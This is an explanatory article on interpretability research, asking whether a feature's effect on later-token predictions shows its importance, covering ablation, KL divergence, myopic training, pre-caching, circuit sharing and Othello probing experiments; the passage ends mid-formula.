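# Does a feature's influence on future-token prediction show how important it is to a language model?

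## Background: features, later predictions and what "important" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that reads a passage and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Interpretability research studies what happens inside the network as it makes these predictions. Much of this research works with features, which are directions in the model's internal activations that represent some property of the text, such as a noun being plural. Researchers can switch off one feature while the model runs and compare the model's predictions with and without it. Sometimes the prediction of the very next word changes, and sometimes that prediction hardly changes but one several words later does. A delayed change may be evidence that the feature is important, because a feature that doesn't affect the next word could still affect a later one. The strength of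 that evidence depends on how information travels through the model and on what "important" means.

### How a transformer predicts text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of less common ones. Each token has a position, and at every position the model predicts the next token. If each word in "The dogs that the woman sees are" is one token, the token to predict at "dogs" is "that", and at "sees" it is "are".

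For each token the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector starts off the residual stream at that position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel: each component of the model reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. The components come in layers, and a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, write the update for the Pythia family of open models as

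$$r_j^{\ell} = r_j^{\ell-1} + O_j^{\ell} + m_j^{\ell}$$

where $r_j^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $j$ after layer $\ell$, $O$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer the model scores the stream against a vector for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Pythia-70M, the small model at the centre of their study, has six layers, 512 numbers in each stream and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens.

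Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head gives weights only to that position and earlier ones, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. So whatever the model has computed at "dogs" can affect the prediction at "sees" in only two ways. A head at "sees" can read from "dogs" directly, or a head at a position in between can read from "dogs" first, and a head in a higher layer can then move that information to "sees". A feature that first appears after the last attention step cannot reach later positions.

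When a model writes its own text, a feature can also influence later predictions from outside the network, by changing which token the model chooses and adds to its input. Experiments on a fixed passage rule this out because the later tokens stay the same whatever the researcher does to the activations.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and ablation

The word "feature" has had several meanings in this field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and nodes in a circuit among them, and identifies the directions a sparse autoencoder learns as the dominant current meaning. Single neurons were the obvious first candidates, but many respond to unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe a neuron in an image classifier that fired for both lipstick and wild boars.

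A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few active features. In the version that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained, an encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths and keeps only the $k$ largest:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e)$$

A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of $h$ from the few nonzero strengths in $z$, and training reduces the squared error between $h$ and this approximation. Each entry in $z$ is one feature's strength, and the decoder holds that feature's direction. The SAEs for GPT-2 in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 features for a residual stream of 768 numbers.

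This procedure doesn't guarantee that a feature means something or that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore requires that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it. The survey adds that a structure that meets both criteria may be only one of several representations of the same concept in the model. Still, explaining a model's behavior can take fewer SAE features than neurons. In a test on subject–verb agreement, *RelP* (2025) reports that about 100 SAE features account for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while it takes roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half.

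Testing causal relevance requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, in which the researcher sets the feature's strength to zero at some position and lets the rest of the model run. One way to do this is to decode the edited strengths and replace the original vector with the result, but this also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* avoids this problem by subtracting only the chosen features' contributions from the residual stream. Other interventions set the feature's strength to an average value, or to its value in a different sentence, instead of zero.

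### Measuring the change in a prediction

A prediction is a whole probability distribution, so comparing two predictions takes a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For an original distribution $P$ and an altered one $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

with the sum running over every possible next token.

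Suppose only two tokens could follow "The dogs that the woman sees". The intact model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1. After the ablation, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23. Identical distributions would give zero. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.31, so the order matters, and the intact model usually comes first.

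The formula for KL divergence gives no special weight to the token that actually comes next, so it counts any change in the predicted probabilities, whether the change makes the model's prediction better or worse.

### The plural feature on "dogs"

Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for the features behind number agreement in Pythia-70M, using pairs of sentences such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". One feature they found, in the first layer's MLP, activates strongly on plural nouns and weakly on singular ones. Attention has not yet affected this MLP's input, so the feature depends only on the noun.

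To test the feature's effect, they ran the plural sentence but gave the feature its value from the singular one. The model's preference between singular and plural verbs, measured across 367 pairs of verb forms, shifted strongly towards the singular. The reverse swap, making a singular noun look plural, worked less well, which is one of several signs that the model treats singular as the default and marks only the plural. They also tracked a second feature, which appears at "sees" and promotes plural verbs. Changing the first feature, on "dogs", moved the second an average of three quarters of the way from its value in the plural sentence to its value in the singular one.

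The information takes two paths to the verb. On the shorter path, attention at the final token reads directly from the subject noun, and a single head carries 56% of the connection between the two features. The longer path goes through the token right after the subject, here "that". Competing singular and plural features at that token together set the strength of another plural-verb feature further along. A plural noun strengthens this plural-verb feature partly by weakening the singular feature, which would otherwise suppress it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found no path with more than two hops.

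A larger model shows a similar arrangement. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces subject-verb agreement in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. It reports that one attention head carries most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb.

So the plural feature matters a good deal for "are". It should matter little for "that", since English allows a relative clause after "the dog" as readily as after "the dogs". (Solinsky and Pakhomov scored only the number of the verb, so this half of the example rests on grammar and not on a measurement.)

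Two definitions follow. The immediate influence of a feature is the change in the prediction made at the position where the researcher ablates it. Its later-token influence is the change in the predictions at all later positions in the measured window, added together. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, measure both with KL divergence. If $d_j$ is the divergence between the predictions of token $j$ with and without an ablation at position $i$, then

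$$\text{immediate} = d_{i+1}, \qquad \text{later} = \sum_{j>i+1} d_j$$

and the second divided by the first is their Q ratio. For the plural feature on "dogs", invented but plausible numbers might look like this:

| Prediction made at | Token that follows | KL divergence | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | that | 0.05 | immediate |
| that | the | 0.001 | later |
| the | woman | 0.001 | later |
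| woman | sees | 0.03 | later |
| sees | are | 0.23 | later |

The feature has some immediate influence even if ablating it leaves the probability of "that" unchanged, because the measure covers all possible next words, not just the one that came next. "The dogs" could also continue with "are", and removing the plural feature shifts some probability from "are" to "is". If "are" falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and "is" rises from 0.01 to 0.06, with everything else unchanged, the divergence is already 0.05.

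In the row for "woman", the correct verb is the singular "sees", so the plural subject outside the clause can only interfere with the prediction. Solinsky and Pakhomov found this kind of interference in Pythia-70M, which copies its plural-verb feature onto every token of the relative clause. When they removed that feature at the point where the inner verb was due, the model shifted towards the correct singular. Ablating the plural feature on "dogs" would probably improve the prediction at "woman" and damage the one at "sees", and later-token influence adds these two effects together.

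### Four senses of "important"

Calling the plural feature important may mean that removing it changes the model's output a lot. Immediate and later-token influence both measure this directly, but at different positions. This is a weak sense of importance, because an ablation that shifted probability from "are" to "were" would produce a large divergence without affecting number agreement.

"Important" can also mean that the model needs the feature for a particular task, in which case importance has to be measured on that task. Yao and colleagues measure subject-verb agreement by the agreement gap, the average log ratio of the probability of the right verb form to that of the wrong one. They replace a component's activations with their average value and define necessity as the share of the gap that disappears. On sentences like "The key to the cabinet", ablating a circuit of 18 neurons and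 one attention head in this way cut the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. On object relative clauses, such as "the dogs that the woman sees", necessity was 76%. They score sufficiency separately, as how far swapping in activations from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number moves the model towards that sentence's verb form. Sufficiency was 80% on the object relative clauses.

A third meaning is that the feature has a part in the computation the model normally carries out. A feature can have an effect under intervention without being important in this sense. Solinsky and Pakhomov found one that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they set it on the last token of sentences like the running example. Its ordinary values in those sentences, however, followed the number of the noun inside the relative clause, not that of the main subject. The model was therefore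 not using it to make the verb agree with the main subject, even though its effect suggested that it was part of the agreement mechanism. Ablation is less prone to this error than setting a feature to a high value, since it only removes what is already there, but a change in the output still doesn't show which computation the feature belonged to.

Finally, "important" can refer to the reason training produced the feature. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that most work on the insides of models explains what computations a model performs and neglects why those computations developed. Their example is a kind of neuron that fires for one class of output. These neurons seemed a promising way to interpret a network until later work showed that they were left over from early training and harmed performance. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the paper, made the general point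 to Quanta Magazine (2025) by adapting a famous line about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training.

That may be too strong. An ablation result on a finished model holds for that model however it came about, but inferring a past cause from a present effect does require the history. Yao and colleagues found that the larger Pythia model handled agreement accurately after about 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. Two attention heads did nearly all the carrying at that stage, and by step 18,000 a different head had become the most important. Nobody could have inferred the earlier arrangement from the final one. The plural feature on "dogs" raises the same difficulty. Training may have produced it because it helps with distant verbs, as in the running example, or because it helps when the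 verb comes straight after the noun, as in "The dogs are". In either case, the finished model could show the same influence at "sees".

Why training produced a feature is a question about its origin. The feature's effect on the output, its necessity for a task and its role in the computation concern its function, and "functional importance" covers these three. People may want to use later-token influence, a single number, as evidence for any of the four. When does a large or small value justify a conclusion about each?

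## How training gives a feature its effects on later tokens

Whether the plural feature on "dogs" arose because it helps predict distant verbs depends on how training changes a model. Training begins with random weights. The model predicts every next token in a passage, and its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. An algorithm then computes the gradient, which measures how the total loss would change with a small change to each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Each term in the loss scores a single next-token prediction and includes no separate reward for helping with other predictions. Later losses still affect what the model learns to compute at earlier positions, because later predictions use the results of those computations through attention.

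In "The dogs that the woman sees are", an attention head at "sees" reads from "dogs", so the probability of "are" depends on the activations at "dogs". Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, follows this dependence in reverse, from the loss at "sees" through the head to the activations at "dogs", and then to the weights that produced them. An error in predicting "are" can therefore change how the model processes plural nouns.

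A 2023 forum post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, concluded that a model will sometimes give up accuracy on the next token to gain accuracy on later ones. In its example, a passage begins "The Eiffel Tower", and the model starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location as soon as it has read the name. The location doesn't help predict the next word, which is almost certainly "is".

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, put this into a formula. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position, but suppose for a moment that each position $i$ had its own copy, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the expected loss at position $j$, the gradient of the total loss is

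$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

with all the copies set equal again at the end. For a passage of three tokens there are six terms:

$$\begin{matrix} \nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1 & \nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2 & \nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3 \\ & \nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2 & \nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3 \\ & & \nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3 \end{matrix}$$

The terms on the diagonal improve each position's computation for its own prediction, and the terms to the right of the diagonal improve it for later predictions. The lower left is empty because no position receives information from a later one. When Wu and colleagues measured both parts in checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the diagonal part was larger throughout training.

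### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and myopic training

There are two explanations for why activations at one position are useful at later ones. Under pre-caching, the off-diagonal terms have trained the model to compute features at that position because they help later predictions, even if they don't help the current one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes features for the current prediction, and the same features happen to help later ones. Either explanation could account for the plural feature on "dogs".

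To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained models without the off-diagonal terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use activations from earlier positions, but no gradient flows back to those activations. The loss at "sees" can still train the weights an attention head uses to read from "dogs", because those weights count as part of the later position's computation. That loss can't train the model to prepare information at "dogs" for use at "sees", though it can still change the computation at "dogs" as a side effect, because both positions use the same weights.

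Formally, weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

where the last argument is the set of weights in use at position $i$ and the others are those in use before it. In words, with the computation at all earlier positions held fixed, no other weights would make the current predictions better. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model of the same design can reach. The breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts a small gap. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to weights of this kind, but only for loss functions with a single smooth valley, which transformers don't have. In practice they estimate the gap by training one model each way and comparing losses.

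A small gap does not quite rule out pre-caching, because a model might devote much of its capacity to later tokens and gain about as much there as it loses on the current one. So they also estimate a "local myopia bonus", the amount by which current predictions would improve if the model could ignore later tokens at this position but still use the same information from earlier positions.

### A task that rewards pre-caching

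The clearest evidence for pre-caching comes from an artificial task in which the useful computation is known in advance. The model receives a sequence of 64 pairs $(x_n, z_n)$. Each $x_n$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and each $z_n$ is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. At every position the model has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

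When $z_n$ is 0, the answer at position $n$ is the current number, $x_n$. When $z_n$ is 1, the answer is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers. Neither case uses $\sin(10x_n)$, so computing it at position $n$ doesn't help compute the answer there. But the answer at any of the next ten positions includes it if $z$ is 1 at that position.

The models had two layers. With pre-caching, the first layer can compute one sine at each position, and attention in the second layer can then add up the ten results. Without pre-caching, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in its single MLP, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

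Wu and colleagues report the Huber loss, a measure of error that punishes large misses less severely than squared error does, divided by $p$:

| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At $p = 1$ the myopic model scored 1.26, the same as a model that always outputs zero. The ordinary model came close to solving the task. Linear probes, which are simple models that estimate a quantity from the activations, recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ from the ordinary model after its first layer. The probes couldn't have computed the sine themselves, since its correlation with $x_n$ is below $10^{-20}$.

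The most surprising result is for $p = 0.01$, where the chance that none of the next ten answers uses a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. The ordinary model learned to compute it anyway. So training can produce a feature for later use even if most instances of it are never used.

### Multiplication, GPT-2 and Pythia

Multiplication is a more natural task with a similar structure. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits, written with one token per digit and the last digit first. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got every digit of the answer right 99% of the time, compared with 26% for the myopic model. On the easier problem of multiplying a three-digit number by an eight-digit one, both models got essentially every answer right.

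Wu and colleagues also padded the numbers with extra zeros. Predicting the next padding zero takes almost no computation, so a model can work on the product at those positions if training rewards this. For five-digit numbers padded to ten digits, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time, better than without the extra padding. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%. They think the longer input also made it harder for the myopic model's attention to find the right digits, so the loss of pre-caching may not explain the whole drop.

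The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. The models were again the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and were trained from scratch on 4.6 million 64-token passages from a collection of web search data. The table gives the average loss per token on held-out text.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Free to neglect the future, but reading an ordinary model's past | 3.26 |
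| Unable to read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. The benefit of being able to read earlier positions at all is 2.05, the difference between the first and last rows, and the myopic model gets about 94% of it. The local myopia bonus, in the third row, is only 0.02. This is the gain for a model trained only for its current predictions while a frozen ordinary model supplied the information from earlier positions, so ordinary training sacrificed little at each position to help later ones. Within a passage, the myopic model was slightly better on the first few tokens and then fell behind, as expected if it could use all its computation for the next token but had less and less prepared information to draw on.

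Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, because GPT-2 was already an old design in 2024 and small models may have little capacity to spare for later tokens. They used 10 million passages of 64 tokens. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap widened as the models grew. But these models started from published checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have been losing pre-caching that they had learned earlier and had little time to replace. The informal experiments behind *How LLMs are and are not myopic* avoid this problem because they used models trained from scratch, four of each kind, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The gap was minimal at the smallest size and also grew with model size, though the post gives no figures.

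Even the largest of these models is tiny by today's standards, so the trend with size probably matters more than the 0.12 figure. The gap also depends on the text. Rofin and colleagues found a much larger one in very small models trained on children's stories. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's early computation reveals about the tokens it later produces. This information declined steadily with distance for sequences from a formal grammar but persisted on a task that required planning. These results don't support a general claim that language models pre-cache or that they don't.

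### Features that come from other positions

In both explanations so far, a feature originates from the position where it appears or from later positions that read from it. Rofin and colleagues point out a third possibility, which they call circuit sharing. A feature that is useful at one position can appear at another simply because the model applies the same weights at both.

To define it, they pick one vector in the residual stream, at layer $k$ and position $i$, and ask which parts of the gradient pass through it. Their tool is the stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a vector's value unchanged when the model runs but lets no gradient through during backpropagation. Let $L_j$ be the loss of the prediction made at position $j$, and $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ the same loss with a stop-gradient on the chosen vector. The two have the same value and differ only in their gradients. The three parts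 are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \nabla_\theta L_i - \nabla_\theta L_i^{\mathrm{sg}} \\
\text{pre-cached} &= \sum_{j \ne i}\left(\nabla_\theta L_j - \nabla_\theta L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\right) \\
\text{shared} &= \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}
\end{aligned}$$

Each subtraction leaves only the routes through the chosen vector. The direct part is the current prediction's contribution through that vector, and the pre-cached part is the contribution of later predictions through it. Positions before $i$ contribute to neither part, because they can't read from $i$. The shared part is everything that reaches the weights by other routes.

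The direct, pre-cached and shared parts add up to the full gradient. Each stop-gradient term appears once with a minus sign, in the direct or the pre-cached part, and once with a plus sign in the shared part, so these terms cancel and leave $\sum_j \nabla_\theta L_j$, the gradient of the whole loss. The split is exact because the shared part is defined as whatever is left over. The shared part therefore mixes different kinds of gradient, including the gradient for weights above layer $k$, which can't affect a feature at layer $k$.

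In the sentence "The cats are asleep, but the dogs that the woman sees are awake", let the chosen vector be the activations at "dogs". The direct part comes from predicting the word after "dogs", which could plausibly have been "are". The pre-cached part comes from all the later predictions, including the second "are". The first "are" contributes to the shared part, because training on that prediction favors weights that mark "cats" as plural, and those weights will mark "dogs" as plural too. A plural feature could therefore appear on "dogs" even if the direct and pre-cached parts had no effect.

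The earlier contrast between pre-caching and breadcrumbs does not treat this case separately. The loss after "cats" is an ordinary diagonal term in Wu and colleagues' sum over positions, so a myopic model still learns from it. Myopic training can therefore produce a feature at a position where the immediate prediction has no use for it. The two schemes also classify some terms differently. If the loss at "sees" changes how the model processes "woman", Wu and colleagues count that as an off-diagonal term, but the other scheme counts it as shared when the chosen vector is at "dogs", because the gradient never passes through "dogs".

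Unlike pre-caching, circuit sharing can only spread a feature that helps predict the next token at some position. Rofin and colleagues call a feature NTP-useless at a position if an optimal next-token predictor doesn't need it there. Myopic training won't produce a feature that is NTP-useless at every position, except by accident, because nothing rewards the model for computing it. The sines in the artificial task are NTP-useless at every position, which is why the myopic models did so badly. Many mechanisms that need two attention layers have the same problem, since the first layer's output may not help prediction until the second layer reads it at a later position.

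To block circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues train a model with one set of weights for positions before some point $m$ and another set for the rest. Later positions can still read from earlier ones and send gradient back to them, so pre-caching remains possible. But a feature that is useful only at later positions can no longer appear at earlier ones just because the weights are the same. Combining this with myopic training blocks both circuit sharing and pre-caching. In their experiments with the board game Othello, both contributed to features for squares that did not affect the next legal move.

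### Giving the two roles separate vectors

If the activations at a position both make the current prediction and store information for later ones, the two roles might interfere with each other. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this with a transformer that uses different vectors for each role. They insert the same dummy token after each real token, and the model makes its predictions only at the dummies. Later positions can read the activations at real tokens throughout the passage, but can read those at a dummy only while it is among the 64 most recent. The real tokens form a "state" stream that stores information, and the dummies form a "prediction" stream. Both streams use the same weights, and the only new parameter is the dummy's starting vector.

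The dummies give the model twice as many steps of computation, which might help by itself. Two of the control models therefore have dummies as well. One keeps the activations at both kinds of token readable forever, which doubles the memory and lets the prediction stream store information again. The other makes the dummy do both jobs, so that later positions read its activations for the long term and the real tokens' only within the window. All models in the comparison trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. These are the losses at the smallest and largest of five sizes:

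| Model | 53 million parameters | 1.68 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 3.107 | 2.458 |
| Dummies, double memory | 3.073 | 2.411 |
| Dummies do both jobs | 3.086 | 2.410 |
| Separate streams | 3.065 | 2.390 |

Separate streams had the lowest loss at every size, and their lead over the standard transformer grew from 0.042 to 0.068. Most of that growth came from the extra computation, since the advantage over the model whose dummies do both jobs stayed at about 0.02. The advantage over the double-memory model was 0.008 at the smallest size and around 0.02 at the others. The comparison with the both-jobs model is not entirely fair, because every dummy starts from the same vector, so what its first layer stores for the long term contains no information about the text. But the double-memory model doesn't have this handicap, and it also had a higher loss than separate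 streams. In a smaller check with three random seeds, Monea and colleagues found that the advantage over both controls was too consistent to be chance.

The gradients changed as the hypothesis predicts. Compared with a standard transformer, losses at later positions contributed more to the gradient in the state stream, relative to the position's own loss, and less in the prediction stream. The model also depended more on what it had stored. Cutting off everything more than 64 tokens back hurt its performance 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as it hurt the both-jobs control's.

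The two roles seem to compete within one vector, but the competition looks mild. The advantage of 0.02 is about what Wu and colleagues found when they trained a GPT-2-sized model without optimizing its computation at each position for later predictions. The agreement may be partly luck, since the data and the comparisons differ. It is also unclear whether separating the roles is worthwhile in practice. At equal training compute, the standard transformer did better with smaller budgets and worse only with larger ones.

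*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, makes the separation stricter and achieves it with less computation. Later positions can't read from the prediction stream at all. (*Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the main path never reads from an added branch.) In Langford and colleagues' test with a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, separation lowered the loss from 2.896 to 2.867. When they gave the standard model the same total number of arithmetic operations, the version that used separation from the start had a loss 0.006 higher than the standard model, while versions that switched it on late in training still had a slightly lower loss. They had no control with extra computation but no separation, so the result is weaker evidence about competition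 than the original experiments.

*LightMTP* (2026) studies the same conflict by training models to predict several tokens ahead. As more information about future tokens became readable from the last layer, next-token prediction eventually got worse. For the same gain in future-token prediction, two existing methods worsened next-token prediction about a hundred times as much as the best new method did. Storing information for later tokens can therefore harm next-token prediction, but the amount of harm depends heavily on the training method.

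### Later effects without a later purpose

We can't tell from this how any particular feature arose. Competition between the two roles is an average over everything a model stores, and a single feature may help predict both the next token and later ones without a tradeoff. The plural feature could do both whenever a verb might come right after the noun.

The myopic GPT-2 shows that a feature can affect later predictions even if the model didn't learn it for that purpose. The model was trained so that the loss at later tokens never rewarded it for preparing information at earlier positions. Its later predictions still depended heavily on those positions, since it kept about 94% of the benefit of reading them. Some of that benefit comes just from seeing which words occurred. But attention in the higher layers also reads features that the model has computed, and training can teach it to use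 any that are there. Ablating such a feature would change the predictions at later tokens, but it would be wrong to take this as proof of pre-caching.

A small effect on later outputs can also be misleading. In the artificial task with $p = 0.01$, the model computed every sine only because a later answer might use it, and about nine times out of ten none did. Ablating one of those unused sines should leave the later outputs nearly unchanged.

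A large effect at "sees" is therefore compatible with all three origins for the plural feature on "dogs". The loss at "sees" may have shaped the feature through attention. The feature may instead have developed because "are" often comes right after a plural noun, and the head at "sees" then came to use the existing feature. Or it may have developed mainly at other nouns and also appear on "dogs" because the model uses the same weights at every position. Deciding between these origins requires evidence from training, such as a second model trained with one of the routes blocked.

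## Small models in which a feature's usefulness is known

Evidence from training is easiest to collect in models small enough to train several times. Rofin and colleagues trained such models on tasks where they could work out whether a feature helps predict the next token. They measured how much the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient each contributed to that feature.

### Attributing a feature to parts of the gradient

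The method trains the same model twice. After the first run, the researchers fit linear probes to the trained model's residual stream, one for each layer and position. Each probe supplies a direction $w$ for some property, such as the color of a disc on a game board, so the features come from probes and not from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers then retrain the model from the same random initial weights, with the same data in the same order, so that the second run repeats the first. They need the second run because the directions don't exist until the first one ends, and storing every gradient from the first run would take far too much disk space.

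During the second run they track how far the feature still is from its final form. If $\theta$ is the current set of weights, $\theta^*$ the final set and $r(x)$ the residual stream vector for passage $x$, the feature mismatch is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle w, r_{\theta}(x)\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}(x)\rangle\big)^2$$

where $\langle w, r\rangle$ is the strength of the feature in that vector. The influence of one part of the gradient, $G$, is

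$$I(G) = \langle \nabla_\theta R,\; G\rangle$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive value means that this part of the step brought the feature closer to its final form. The integrated influence is the sum of these values over all training steps. For plain gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$, the sum of the three parts' integrated influences, multiplied by $\eta$, roughly equals the mismatch at the start of training.

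Suppose a feature has strength 0 in the untrained model and 2 in the finished one, so the mismatch starts at 2. The direct part might account for 1.5 of this, the shared part for 0.8 and the pre-cached part for −0.3. The feature would then come mostly from training on the current prediction, and the losses at later positions would on balance have reduced its strength.

These models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that follows a running average of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. The rescaling depends on the whole gradient, so the step doesn't split directly into three parts. Rofin and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average for each part of the gradient and rescale all three by the same factors, so that the results add up to the step Adam takes.

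Integrated influence describes how training built a feature, whereas the similarly named later-token influence of an ablation describes how the feature affects a finished model's predictions.

### Two tasks with a random first half

The simplest tests use sequences of 20 tokens, each an A, B or C. The first ten are random. In the Majority task, the last ten all repeat the most frequent token in the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often came right after an A. If the first ten are A B A C C A B C C B, the last ten are all C in Majority and all B in Conditioned Majority.

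No feature of the sequence can help predict a random token, so every feature is NTP-useless until the tenth position, where the model has to predict the first token of the second half. Before that point, Rofin and colleagues looked for the most frequent token so far in Majority, and for whether the preceding token is an "A" in Conditioned Majority. They trained two-layer models with and without myopic training, in each case with either one set of weights or a separate set for each half. The table gives the average accuracy on the first token of the second half.

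| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Separate weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic, separate weights | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Myopic training does little harm in Majority because one attention head can count the tokens when the answer is due, with no preparation at earlier positions. In Conditioned Majority, the first layer has to mark each token that follows an "A" so that the second layer can collect the marked tokens. The mark is of no use at its own position, so myopic training doesn't reward the model for computing it, and accuracy falls to about three quarters.

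The probes detected both features in the random half of ordinary models, and detected them least reliably in myopic models with separate weights. Allowing either pre-caching or circuit sharing improved the scores. In Majority, the running count in the first half came mainly from the shared part of the gradient. The model tracks the leading token even at positions where this doesn't help, such as the fifth, because it uses the same weights at positions where it does. It probably doesn't need the count from the fifth position for its later answer either, since an attention head can count the raw tokens.

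The results for Conditioned Majority were less clear. With separate weights, pre-caching produced the "A" feature, as the two-step solution requires. With a single set of weights, no part of the gradient clearly dominated, and the probes found the feature less reliably. Rofin and colleagues suspect that this model learned a shortcut instead of the intended solution. So even in a task designed around one mechanism, the model may not rely on a feature that should be essential.

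### Squares that don't affect the next move

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. Researchers train transformers on lists of moves, one token per move, and test whether the models keep track of the board. The models' input doesn't include the board, but the moves determine it completely.

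A disc can be irrelevant to the next move and still matter later. Suppose it is White's turn, and the last four squares of a row are an empty square, a black disc, a white disc, and, at the edge, a disc of unknown color. White can play on the empty square whatever color the edge disc is, because the black disc would be trapped between two white ones. If a later move turns that white disc black, the edge disc's color determines whether White can still play there.

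Rofin and colleagues call a square NTP-useful on a given board if flipping the color of its disc changes the set of legal moves, and NTP-useless otherwise. This test can miss useful squares. When two separate lines each make the same move legal, flipping a disc in either one may change nothing, so both discs count as useless even though the model needs information about at least one of the lines.

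They trained a six-layer model on about five million random games and measured integrated influence for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

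The direct part helps build the features for useful squares but makes no detectable contribution to those for useless squares. The model still represents useless squares because the other two parts contribute positively to their features. Judging by the midpoints of the intervals, the total contribution for useless squares is a little under half of that for useful ones, and most of it comes from the shared part. This makes sense because a square that is useless on one board is useful on many others, and the model applies the same weights to every board.

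It is less obvious why pre-caching contributed nothing measurable to the useful squares, since a disc that matters now will often matter a few moves later. The results for individual squares were noisy and changed during the game. There was only one training run, so the intervals can't reflect variation between runs. The contrast between the two direct intervals is safer evidence than the exact size of any one part.

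The probes agree with the gradients. In every layer they recovered useful squares better than useless ones, and the difference grew towards the last layer. But comparing raw probe scores has a weakness, which Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets out: a probe may score well just because simple facts about the input already give the answer away. Garg rescales the score as

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

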